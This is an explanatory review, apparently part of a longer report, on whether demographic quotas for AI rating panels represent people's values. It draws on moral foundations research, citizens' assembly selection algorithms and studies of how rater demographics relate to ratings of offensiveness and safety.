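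Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, is one attempt to measure such differences. The original version had five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity covers the sense that some acts are degrading or unnatural even if they hurt nobody. People answer a questionnaire about how relevant various considerations are when they judge right and wrong, and whether they agree with moral statements.

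These scores often predict political views better than demographics do. Koleva and colleagues (2012) examined positions on divisive moral and political issues in a large sample of volunteers. *Morality and politics* (Miles and Vaisey, 2015) reports that moral orientations typically explained more of the variance in that study than age, gender, religious attendance or interest in politics, and that concern with purity was an especially strong predictor. Churches have clear teachings on abortion and sexuality, so one would expect attendance to be most informative on those subjects. It may still be informative, because purity scores may capture some of what people learn in church, and volunteers who fill in a morality questionnaire online are not a cross-section of churchgoers.

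Miles and Vaisey ran a broader comparison on a nationally representative sample of 1,508 American adults, surveyed in 2012. They used 19 moral measures from four research traditions, including the five foundations and psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and universalism. The moral measures accounted for 33% of the variance in people's positions on a liberal-to-conservative scale that combined ideology with party identification. Gender, race, education, income, age, marital status, region and religious affiliation together accounted for 21%.

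The difference is moderate, and both figures leave most of the variation unexplained. When the researchers dropped people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans, the moral measures explained 24% of the variation. Some of the moral questions are also close to political ones. One of the items that best distinguished liberals asked about equal treatment and equal opportunities, and another asked about caring for nature. Miles and Vaisey argue that the few openly political items do not account for their result, but an attitude will usually predict a related attitude better than a demographic trait such as age does.

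When they added demographic traits to the model, the links between moral values and politics barely changed in most cases. If moral values were mostly a product of age, race, education and other demographic traits, those links should have shrunk. Moral values and demographics appear to be largely separate, so a panel that matches the population on demographics could still have the wrong mix of moral outlooks.

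*Moral Values and Voting* (Enke, 2018) supports this with a survey of about 4,000 Americans that measured how much weight people give to universalist values, such as impartial fairness, relative to communal ones, such as loyalty and respect for authority. The rater who would report the brother leans universalist. This measure had little or no correlation with income or education, but it did predict behaviour, such as whether people gave to national charities or to their local communities. It also explained more of the variation in voting than income, religiosity, education or population density did. Quotas for income and education would therefore do almost nothing to balance a panel on these values.

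Moral values can also change over time. Enke found that among Americans who took the moral foundations questionnaire on a research website, universalism fell considerably between 2008 and 2018, especially in rural areas. These people chose to take part, so a change in who visited the website could explain some of the trend.

### Differences within and between countries

A developer whose chatbot has users around the world might set rater quotas by nationality. Disagreement about values can be divided into disagreement within countries and disagreement between them, just as it can for demographic groups inside one country.

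Early evidence suggested that little of the variation in moral views lies between countries. A 2011 comparison found that people from South, East and Southeast Asia cared more about loyalty and purity than people from Western countries did, and only very slightly more about care, fairness and authority. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, note that all these differences were smaller than gaps within a culture, such as those between men and women or between liberals and conservatives. But the 2011 participants had found a Western academic website and answered in English. Asians who do that may resemble Westerners more than their neighbours do, which would make the difference between countries look smaller than it is.

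Comparing two countries' averages also requires that a score of 4 out of 5 for loyalty mean the same thing in both, a property researchers call measurement invariance. Tests in 27 countries found that a short version of the questionnaire lacked this property, and a separate study found that Iranians and Americans answered in such different patterns that their raw scores weren't directly comparable. A gap between two countries might therefore reflect a difference in values, a habit of choosing extreme answers, or a word that has different connotations in translation.

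Atari and colleagues built a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, to address some of these faults, and tested it in local languages in 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality, the idea that people should receive the same, and proportionality, the idea that they should receive what they have earned. A person can care about both, but the old questionnaire did not measure them separately. The main validation study had 3,902 participants in 19 populations, or about 200 in each, which is enough to estimate a national average but few for comparing groups within a country.

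Researchers have found that moral concerns are also related differently in different populations. For instance, people who care about purity might also tend to value authority in one country, while the two concerns might be only weakly related in another. A developer who matched a panel to each country's average scores could miss this, because averages don't show which values go together in the same person.

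### Limits of the evidence

Most of this research relies on self-reports. Respondents may misremember or misstate how they voted, and many moral scales are short and noisy. In Miles and Vaisey's data, the care and loyalty scales had a reliability of about 0.5, so roughly half of the variation in scores was noise. Even a trait that perfectly predicted people's real concern for loyalty could explain only about half of the variance in their loyalty scores. Poor measurement therefore partly explains the weak links between demographics and values, and the true links may be somewhat stronger.

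The demographic categories are also coarse. "Hispanic" covers Cuban Americans in southern Florida, who lean Republican, and Hispanic voters in San Francisco and Chicago, who don't. Kuriwaki and colleagues counted anyone of partly Hispanic background as Hispanic, which alone typically raised the group's estimated Republican vote by two points. For most of their analysis, they combined Asian American, Native American and multiracial voters into a single "other" category because the survey had too few of them.

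Demographic labels also don't record how much a group matters to the person. Kim and Zilinsky stress that they tested labels, and that belonging to a group differs from feeling that one belongs. In the interview for the Niskanen Center, Kim suggested that how strongly people identify with a group may shape their votes more than the label does. People who see being Black, Catholic or working-class as central to who they are may think more like others who feel the same. If so, asking raters how important a group is to them could make the demographic information more useful, though their answers would be attitudes rather than demographic facts.

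Finally, nearly all the figures on voting come from the United States, where most political conflict is between two parties and race has an unusual history. Demographic traits might predict votes better in countries whose parties represent particular religions or ethnic groups than in countries whose parties don't. Voting is also quite different from judging a chatbot's joke or its advice on a family quarrel, so the demographic gaps in those judgments could be larger or smaller than the gaps in elections. Measuring them requires ratings from people whose traits the researchers know.

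## What citizens' assemblies show

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who spend several days or weekends learning about a policy question, discussing it and agreeing on recommendations. Organisers use demographic quotas to make the members resemble the public. By 2021, more than 40 organisations were running assemblies in over 25 countries (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, 2021). Some organisers ask members for their opinions before any discussion, using questions from national surveys. Researchers can then check whether a group that matches the population on demographic traits also matches it on opinions.

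### From invitation to panel

Organisers first invite thousands of randomly chosen people or households. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers. The organisers then draw the panel from this pool by a lottery that must meet quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

Six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK to advise on reaching net zero emissions by 2050. In November 2019, the organisers sent 30,000 invitation letters, 80% to random addresses across the country and 20% to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where they expected fewer replies. Elstub, Farrell and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* that 1,748 people volunteered, or 5.8% of those invited. A computer drew 110 of them to match the population on age, gender, education, ethnicity, region, urban or rural residence and concern about climate change. Twenty-three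 dropped out, and the organisers replaced them with similar volunteers. In the end, 108 people took part.

*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that usually 2% to 5% of the people contacted agree to take part. The rate can be higher when the topic is controversial. DemocracySpot's *New publication*, a collection of posts by Tiago Peixoto and Paolo Spada, cites a 2017 assembly on Brexit, for which 23% of the 5,000 people contacted agreed to enter the pool.

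Volunteers differ from the public in predictable ways. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that members of Lisbon's assembly, which had no stratified selection, were more likely to have white-collar jobs and had more formal education. Most of the 2,004 people who registered for Switzerland's Citizens' Assembly 2025 were men, but the second lottery corrected the imbalance. Quotas can correct imbalances in the traits they cover, but they can't correct differences between volunteers and the rest of their group, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

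### Leximin and the chances of each volunteer

Lotteries are appealing partly because everyone has the same chance. Quotas make the chances unequal, because volunteers from groups that are scarce in the pool must have a higher chance than the rest. How unequal the chances are depends on the algorithm that draws the panel.

Suppose an organiser has six volunteers and needs a panel of two, with exactly one graduate and exactly one person who is worried about climate change. Three are worried graduates, one is a worried non-graduate, one is an unworried graduate, and the last, Tom, is an unworried non-graduate. A worried graduate fills both quotas alone, so the other seat must go to Tom. The only other valid panel pairs the worried non-graduate with the unworried graduate. Tom is therefore on three of the four possible panels.

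Older algorithms choose members one at a time, avoiding anyone who seems likely to break a quota later. In this pool, they pick the first person at random and then someone who completes the panel. Each worried graduate has a 1/6 chance of being picked first and a 1/18 chance of being picked after Tom, or 22% in total. Tom's chance is 67%, and the other two have 33% each.

An algorithm called leximin instead calculates the fairest probabilities before the draw, making the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Here it gives each of the four panels a 25% chance, so Tom has a 75% chance of a seat and everyone else has 25%. Giving all three worried graduates more than 25% would leave the remaining pair with less.

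The difference is much larger in practice. Flanigan and colleagues compared leximin with a widely used older algorithm on the pools of ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the older algorithm left some volunteers with almost no chance of being chosen. For one panel of 110 drawn from 1,727 volunteers, the average chance was 6.4%, but the lowest was at most 0.03%. Leximin raised the lowest to 2.6%. Volunteers the older algorithm almost never chose tended to have several traits overrepresented in the pool.

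Organisers can also let the public watch the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, they converted leximin's probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels and drew a three-digit number live to choose one. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that their chance of selection was 4.7%, whereas a panel of raters filled by quota gives people no such way to check their chance.

Peixoto and Spada doubt that assemblies are statistically representative, but they still defend lotteries because they stop organised groups from taking over. When the Obama White House let anyone submit questions and vote on them, seven of the ten most popular budget questions were about legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a pressure group. A developer that relies on volunteered feedback runs the same risk, whatever the respondents' demographics.

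Leximin evens out the chances of selection among volunteers, but not between volunteers and everyone else. In their 2020 paper, Flanigan and colleagues try to correct for this by estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation and making the chance of selection inversely proportional to that likelihood. A volunteer with a 2% likelihood of accepting would be two and a half times as likely to get a seat as one with a 5% likelihood. They estimate these likelihoods by comparing volunteers' traits with those in a population survey, so the method can't correct for an attitude that neither source records.

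### Opinions before the discussion

Assembly members change their minds, so only opinions measured before the discussion can show how well the selection worked. *After Climate Assembly UK*, by Elstub, Carrick and Allan, reports that 46% of the members surveyed were "very concerned" about climate change at the first weekend, 56% at the end, and 74% more than two years later. Among the British public, the figure rose only from 52% to 54% between July 2019 and July 2022. *Citizens’ Assemblies* (2025), a critical report by the British think tank Policy Exchange, argues that assemblies are poor predictors of the popular votes that follow them. This is a fair objection to treating their recommendations as forecasts, but the gap may not be due to the selection, because the members had been through the discussion before they made their recommendations.

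The most useful comparison comes from Sweden. Daw, in *Who’s in the Room?*, took the answers that members of the country's first two national assemblies gave before deliberating and compared them with national surveys that had asked the same questions.

The Swedish Food Agency's panel on sustainable, healthy and affordable diets used quotas for demographics and geography only. Its members differed significantly from the public on 9 of 16 questions. They were more concerned about the climate and more favourable to government intervention. Daw also combined the answers into a single score, designed to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. The score accounted for 42% of the variation in the national survey, and the panel's scores differed significantly from the public's.

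The Swedish climate assembly added quotas for voting intention, covering eight parties, and for how worried people were about the climate. It met almost all of its quotas. Its members did not differ significantly from the public on the combined score, which captured 35% of the variation in this survey, and they differed significantly on only 3 of 26 questions. They were more in favour of involving citizens in climate policy, felt more able to do something about the climate themselves, and were more likely to expect the green transition to create jobs. The first two differences are to be expected of people who agreed to give up their time for an assembly. Quotas for party and worry don't remove them, because supporters of every party differ in how much they believe in taking part.

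Neither assembly included the most extreme sceptics of climate policy. The climate assembly's average was close to the public's, but its members did not cover the public's full range of views.

The two assemblies differed in more than their quotas. The climate assembly paid its members more, which may have attracted people with less interest in the subject. The topics and survey questions also differed, and a quota on climate worry naturally improves the match on climate questions. A better test would draw two panels from the same pool at the same rate of pay, and use attitude quotas for only one of them. Still, the food panel's results are a reason not to rely on demographic quotas alone. The panel combined them with random selection, which most rater pools lack, but it differed from the public on more than half the questions. The gap might be smaller for raters, since rating a few answers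 takes less commitment than joining an assembly.

*Fair Enough?* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies finding that members of citizens' assemblies are often more interested in politics than the public, more confident that they can influence it, and more likely to be politically active already. One study found the same pattern even among potential members from less privileged groups. A quota for people with little education may therefore be filled by those who follow politics most closely, and their views may differ from those of the rest of the group.

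### Quotas on attitudes

Assemblies rarely use attitude quotas, but Elstub and colleagues recommend using them more widely after evaluating the British climate assembly. Its organisers asked every volunteer how concerned they were about climate change and selected members so that the mix of answers matched a national Ipsos MORI poll. The table compares that poll with members' answers when they volunteered and at the first weekend.

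| Concern about climate change | Public, July 2019 | Members at recruitment | Members at first weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Fairly concerned | 33% | 33% | 43% |
| Not very concerned | 9% | 15% | 11% |
| Not at all concerned | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The organisers deliberately gave the two unconcerned groups combined about three more places than their share of the population warranted, but only three members were "not at all concerned", about half as many as on a proportional panel. As in Sweden, firm sceptics were underrepresented even with an attitude quota. An organiser who wants firm sceptics on the panel needs a separate quota for them and enough of them in the pool to fill it.

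Attitudes can also change after recruitment. In the table, the share of members who were unconcerned fell from 17% to 12% before the assembly had heard any evidence. A few members are missing from the later survey, which may account for some of the change, but the evaluation also concluded that concern had risen. It advises organisers to disclose as little as possible about the topic during recruitment, so that enthusiasts are less likely to volunteer and members don't research the subject in advance. This is hard to do with attitude quotas, because asking people how much they worry about climate change reveals the topic.

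Organisers also have to decide which attitudes to use for quotas. Two people who are both very concerned about climate change may disagree about nuclear power or a tax on flights. Peixoto and Spada ask whether organisers should also consider ideology, opinions on the assembly's topic, personality and past political activity. Organisers then need a survey that shows how common each attitude is in the population, and any errors in that survey will carry over into the quotas.

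Volunteers can also lie to improve their chances, and organisers have more trouble checking a claim about worry than a claim about age. Suppose that Tom, in the earlier example, is really a fourth worried graduate. If he says so, he has no chance of a seat, because the only valid panel is the worried non-graduate with the unworried graduate. If he claims to be an unworried non-graduate, his chance under leximin rises to 75%, because the other worried graduates can only be chosen alongside someone with those traits. The panel he joins will then appear balanced but consist of two worried graduates.

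*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) describes earlier research showing that volunteers in real pools, too, could exploit leximin by lying in this way, sometimes making their selection certain. This is not evidence that anyone has done so. An alternative called minimax makes the highest individual chance of selection as low as possible, which limits what a liar can gain. But it doesn't protect people with low chances, and may leave many with none.

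Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks. In its basic form, it minimises the following sum:

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

The first term grows if anyone's chance is much higher than average, and the second grows if anyone's is much lower. The table shows all three rules applied to the six volunteers after Tom has lied.

| Rule | Tom | Each of the three other worried graduates | Each of the remaining two |
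|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Minimax | 50% | 50% divided among them in any way, so two may have no chance | 50% |
| Goldilocks | 58% | 19% | 42% |

In most of the real pools that Baharav and Flanigan tested, Goldilocks kept both the lowest and the highest chance of selection close to the best possible. It reduces the reward for lying, but Tom can still raise his chance from zero to 58% by lying.

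### Whether the public accepts the result

Demographic quotas could be worthwhile even if they do little to match opinions, as long as people more readily accept decisions made by members who resemble them. Paulis and colleagues tested this with a survey experiment in Luxembourg, whose government held a climate assembly in 2022. They told respondents how well the assembly actually represented various social and political groups, then measured how willing respondents were to accept its recommendations.

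Information about the members had little effect overall, but it mattered when it contradicted what people already thought of such assemblies. People who had been neutral or opposed became more willing to accept the recommendations when they learned that the assembly represented groups fairly, particularly their own. Learning that it represented groups poorly made no difference to them, presumably because they already expected that. Supporters reacted badly to evidence that the members lacked social or political diversity. An organisation that advertises a balanced panel might therefore win over some doubters, but it would risk losing supporters if they learned that the panel was unbalanced in some other way.

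An Irish experiment tested demographic balance separately from balance of opinion. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, asked 1,308 people to judge an invented decision about a universal basic income. Parliament always decided against the respondent's own preference, and in most versions an assembly had recommended that decision. An assembly that matched the population raised ratings of the procedure's fairness by about 60% of a standard deviation, compared with parliament deciding alone. Over-representing either graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent by five percentage points cut this gain roughly in half. Some of the gain remained when graduates were over-represented by 20 points, but it disappeared when people who disagreed with the respondent were over-represented by that much.

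Germann concludes that organisers should always select members partly by their views on the policy. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the overrepresented opinions were always ones the respondent disagreed with, while graduates were overrepresented whether or not the respondent had a degree. But it suggests that a demographically balanced panel won't satisfy people who learn that its opinions were skewed against them. These experiments measure whether people accept a panel, and people could accept one that doesn't represent anyone's views accurately.

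### Seats for groups nobody named

With ordinary quotas, organisers must decide in advance which groups to protect. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) proposes a method that protects any sufficiently large group of similar people, even if no one has identified the group. On a panel of 10 drawn from a population of 1,000, any 100 people would be entitled to choose one member and any 200 to choose two. A panel meets the condition economists call the core if no group could use its entitlement to choose representatives whom all its members would find closer to themselves than those on the panel.

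The method measures how similar people are, for example in age, income and education. It then draws a circle around every person and widens all the circles at the same rate. When a circle contains 100 people, they form a group that will receive a seat, and the process continues with everyone else until all ten seats have a group. A lottery fills the seats so that everyone in the population has the same chance of selection. A low-income single woman of 30 and a middle-income married woman of 35 might fall into the same group, although crossed quotas would put them in different cells.

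The guarantee is approximate, because a group might still find representatives closer to all its members, though not more than six times closer for every one of them. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) shows that panels chosen this way can also reach decisions close to the best ones for the whole population. The panel size needed depends on the number of options and the accuracy required, not on the size of the population. Both results assume that organisers can select anyone in the population and that everyone selected takes part, but real assemblies are limited to the few percent who volunteer.

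The organiser must also choose how to measure similarity. If the measure uses only age, income and education, the method guarantees seats to people with similar demographics, who may have different values. To guarantee seats to people with similar values, the organiser would have to ask about their values and include the answers in the measure.

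## What studies of annotators found

Allotting seats by age, income and education represents people's values only if people who share those traits tend to make similar judgments. Researchers can test this directly because some rating datasets record each rater's demographic traits.

Studies of these datasets often find that demographic groups give different ratings on average, and several research teams conclude that developers should recruit more diverse raters. Studies also find that a person's traits usually help very little in predicting that person's own ratings. These findings can look contradictory, but some of them come from the same ratings.

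### Gaps between group averages

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. They recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, which supplied samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. Participants rated how offensive Reddit comments were, rated how polite emails were, rewrote emails to make them more polite, or answered questions about a passage.

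Pei and Jurgens had 262 people rate the offensiveness of 1,500 comments from 1 to 5, with about nine raters per comment. Most comments were borderline cases, where the researchers expected a rater's background to matter most. Another 506 people rated the politeness of emails, also from 1 to 5. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each rater trait shifts a rating when the text and the other traits stay the same.

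| Comparison | Offensiveness, in points | Politeness, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | No significant difference | 0.04 lower |
| Black raters compared with white raters | 0.29 higher | 0.13 higher |
| Ages 60–64 compared with 18–25 | 0.31 higher | 0.25 higher |
| College degree compared with high school | No significant difference | 0.15 lower |

These gaps would have little effect on a panel's overall average. Black people make up about an eighth of the US population, so replacing every Black rater with a white one on a panel that matches the population would lower the average offensiveness rating by about 0.04 points. Even with a proportionate panel, a developer who wants to know how Black raters' views differ has to look at their ratings separately.

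The estimates are also less certain than they appear. The regression accounts for differences between comments but not between individual raters, so it treats 50 ratings from one person as if they came from 50 people. A nationally representative sample of 262 has only about 33 Black raters, and a few unusually strict people among them could produce much of the gap.

Some of the gaps between groups may not reflect differences in values. Black raters and older raters gave higher ratings for both offensiveness and politeness, so they may use the upper end of the five-point scale more. Scores also differed by race, age and education on the reading task, which has right answers. Pei and Jurgens link these differences to known inequalities in education.

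Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average rating of a comment with the score from its original raters. The correlation was 0.66 for white raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, so they concluded that the original raters were probably mostly white. But each comment probably had six or seven new white raters and at most one new Black rater, and averaging over more raters reduces noise. Given how much raters agreed in this dataset, averaging six or seven of them would by itself raise a correlation from about 0.42 to 0.66. The difference in the number of raters could therefore explain most of the gap.

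Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, noticed a similar effect when they compared men's and women's ratings. How well a rater agreed with an average depended more on the number of people in the average than on those people's gender. They studied four tasks: judging the emotions in headlines, the similarity of word pairs, the sentiment of short texts, and whether a writer believes a statement. The only significant difference was in sentiment, where men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative" and women more often chose neutral or the extremes. The researchers had chosen some of the word pairs to bring out gender differences, but men and women did not differ significantly on that task, though one of the two tests came close. Only six people rated the headlines, too few to reveal much, but the other tasks had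 between 353 and 1,480 raters.

### Agreement within groups and across them

Groups with different averages may still contain people who disagree with one another, so Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured agreement directly in *GRASP*. In-group cohesion is how much a group's members agree with one another, and cross-group cohesion is how much they agree with everyone else. Both scores are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The group association index is in-group cohesion divided by cross-group cohesion, so an index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

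They applied this to DICES, a dataset in which 104 Americans judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

| Group | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
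| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

To check whether such results could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the scores. This kept each person's ratings together, which avoids the problem with the POPQUORN regression. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect alone. The index was significant for Latino raters (1.14) and for all four crossed groups in the table. But when many groups are tested, some will look unusual by chance. After a correction for this, only the index for white men, which was based on nine people, remained significant.

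White men stood out by rating conversations "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for raters overall. Marginal quotas on race and gender could fail in this case.

Cohesion was low in every group. Latina women had the highest cohesion of the groups in the table, but their score was only 0.24. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so one Asian woman's answers predicted another's poorly.

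The researchers also analysed D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media comments. Region mattered more in D3 than race did in DICES. The index was 1.36 for raters from sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, but close to 1 for the Indian and Chinese cultural regions. Men and women again showed no significant difference overall, but women in North America had an index of 1.31.

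In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE to study crossed groups more thoroughly. They combined two genders, three generations and five ethnicities into 30 groups and recruited about 20 people for each, 637 in total. The raters judged 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image an AI model had generated from it. When selecting the pairs, the researchers favoured those on which safety reviewers had already disagreed.

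Raters scored how harmful each image was to them and how harmful others would find it. The table shows the chance that a random member of the first group gives a higher score than a random member of the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and white raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

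All these differences are statistically significant but small. If scores followed a bell curve, a chance of 0.57 would mean that ethnicity explained about 1.5% of the variance among equal numbers of Black and white raters. The gaps were narrower when raters estimated other people's reactions, so a developer who asks raters what others would find harmful will miss part of the difference that a diverse panel is meant to capture.

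Some groups defined by a combination of traits were more cohesive than the broader groups they belonged to. Generation Z as a whole had an index of 1.04, which was not significant, while its Black members had an index of about 1.4. But no combination of gender and age had a significant index, and Black women were no more cohesive than Black raters in general.

### Content about the group itself

Demographic differences seem to be larger when raters judge material about their own group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) cite research by Nitesh Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters did. Biester and colleagues suggest that they may have found little difference between groups because their material, such as headlines and pairs of words, rarely targets anyone. Most earlier studies that reported differences had used hate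 speech or racist language.

The DIVE results are consistent with this. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels by drawing five ratings of each image from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. Among the 450 images chosen for bias or stereotypes, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 images, or about 6%, that the other panel passed. That difference would matter to a company looking for harmful pictures, even though the groups' average scores were close. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not check whether an image showed the raters' own group.

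Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, built a model for detecting toxic comments that accounts for both the rater's group and the group the comment is about. It has one component for each group of raters and one for each targeted group, so ten of each require 20 components. A separate component for every pair of groups would require 100 components and far more data, since some pairs account for only about 1% of ratings. The researchers report better predictions for groups than earlier methods.

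Their model also lets a developer give more weight to the targeted group's view. The developer still has to decide whether that group should have more say, as in the earlier example of a joke about Jains.

### Predicting one person's rating

Predicting a rating from the rater's group risks the ecological fallacy. White raters may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean any particular white rater will. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested how much demographic information helps predict individuals' ratings of toxic comments.

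The study used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 Americans. Its basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate part for each rater, trained on that person's other ratings. A second version added a part for each demographic group, such as everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, a third version assigned people to groups at random.

Grouping raters by gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve predictions of their ratings, and neither did grouping them at random. For women's ratings, the scores out of 100 were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. However, the basic model already used each person's ratings of other comments, which may have left little for demographic information to add. The experiment also tested only one trait at a time.

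Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed both limitations in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five existing datasets in which 2,614 people had given 147,297 ratings to 21,632 texts. The raters had judged the intimacy or sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails, or the safety of chatbot conversations. The offensiveness and politeness ratings came from POPQUORN, which two of the researchers, Pei and Jurgens, had created. The safety ratings came from DICES.

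The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person would rate a text. One version received only the text. Another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an arbitrary number that identified the rater, and a fourth received the text, the traits and the number. The researchers trained and tested each version 30 times per task.

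The first test used new texts rated by people whose other ratings had been in the models' training data. Demographic traits improved predictions on all five tasks, but a number identifying each rater improved them much more. Adding traits to the number made no substantial difference.

They then tested the models on people who were not in the training data. An identifying number was useless for these people, as expected, but demographic traits also added almost nothing. If the model had learned how, say, older women with degrees tend to rate comments, it should have been able to apply that to another woman in that group.

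The likely explanation is that some combinations of traits identify a single person. Among the 262 people who rated offensiveness, 17 were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. The model was trained on about 35 of his ratings, labelled with that description, so it could learn, for example, that he was strict about insults and use this to predict his other ratings. The 17 women shared one description, so the model could learn only their average, which predicted each woman's ratings poorly.

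To test this explanation, the researchers compared raters who had unique combinations of traits with raters who had common ones. Demographic information greatly improved predictions for raters with unique combinations but did not consistently improve them for the others. The researchers note that people with rare combinations may instead have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly. But the model failed with new raters, which suggests that it had mostly learned about individuals.

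If quotas that combine demographic traits leave only one person in a subgroup, a developer can't tell from that person's ratings alone whether they reflect the subgroup or just the individual.

The number also helped the model predict how ratings would spread across the scale when people disagreed about a text. This shows that individuals rate in consistent ways, and that much of the disagreement is not random error. Attitudes and moral values may explain some of it.

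The experiment can't rule out a small effect of demographic traits. The test with new people included only 25 raters for safety and 53 for offensiveness, all American. The scoring method also required the model to predict the exact point on the scale, and a group difference of 0.3 points rarely changes which point is most likely.

### Evidence that traits help

Other researchers have had more success with demographic traits. In 2023, Ruyuan Wan, Jaehyung Kim and Dongyeop Kang reported that raters' demographics help predict how much people will disagree about a text. Predicting disagreement is easier than predicting which raters will call a text offensive, but it could help developers decide which texts need more raters.

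The results of Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein (2023) conflict more directly with the 2025 experiment. As Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge, Fleisig and colleagues found that demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while numbers identifying each rater made predictions worse than those based on the text alone. Their model also considered which group a text targeted, so it could use the relationship between rater and target. According to Gupta and colleagues, the model needs detailed information about individuals or survey answers, which may reveal more than a census form does.

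*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that traits can help a model predict how new raters will rate. The study randomly split a dataset of 50,070 comments, rated for hate speech by 11,143 people, into training and test data 1,400 times. Each test used comments and raters that the model had not seen. Demographic information helped more when raters in the training data had mostly agreed and those in the test data had often disagreed. It also helped more when there was more training data and when the combinations of traits in the test data had appeared in training.

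The improvement was small even in the example the paper highlights as a clear gain. Adding the raters' traits raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.660, where 0.5 is chance. When the traits were shuffled among the raters, the AUC was 0.645, so the real traits contained some information. In other divisions of the data, the traits made no difference.

Cai and Zafarani got better results from a model that first makes a prediction from the text alone, then uses demographics to adjust it mainly when the prediction is uncertain. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, also improved predictions by training a model to represent traits and raters' perspectives together instead of attaching the traits to the text. The 2025 experiment put the traits in front of the text as a short description, so it may not have captured all the information in the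 traits.

### How the same ratings support both answers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer a way to reconcile most of these findings. They divide each rating into three parts:

rating = baseline for the text + shift for the rater's demographics + personal remainder

A person's rating of a text can be divided into three parts. The baseline is what a broad population would think of the text, the shift is how far people with the rater's traits tend to depart from that baseline, and the remainder is everything else about the person. Wang and colleagues studied ratings from POPQUORN, DICES and a dataset covering several cultures. No single demographic trait explained more than 2.6% of the variation in ratings of the same text in POPQUORN, 1.7% in DICES, or 6.2% in the dataset covering several cultures. Two raters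 from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

They then asked language models to predict ratings with and without the rater's demographic profile, and compared the predictions with individual ratings, group averages and the average of all raters. These are the results for models that received instructions but no further training.

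| What the model predicts | Measure | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual's rating | Accuracy, where chance is 0.5 | 0.587 | 0.589 |
| A group's average | Squared error, where lower is better | 0.263 | 0.230 |
| All raters' average | Squared error, where lower is better | 0.191 | 0.132 |

Averaging makes the effect of demographics easier to see because personal differences cancel out. If 60% of a group call a comment offensive, even a model that knows this percentage exactly will have a squared error of 0.24 when it predicts individual answers, because 40% of the group disagree. When it predicts the average of 50 raters, the error is only 0.24/50, or about 0.005. An improvement of 0.01 in the estimate would be almost invisible next to an error of 0.24 but obvious next to one of 0.005.

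This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which a quota filled with typical members of each group corrected a pool's average even though the trait was a weak predictor of any one rater's views. But the gaps between groups in these studies are small, so the correction will often be small too, except perhaps for content about particular groups.

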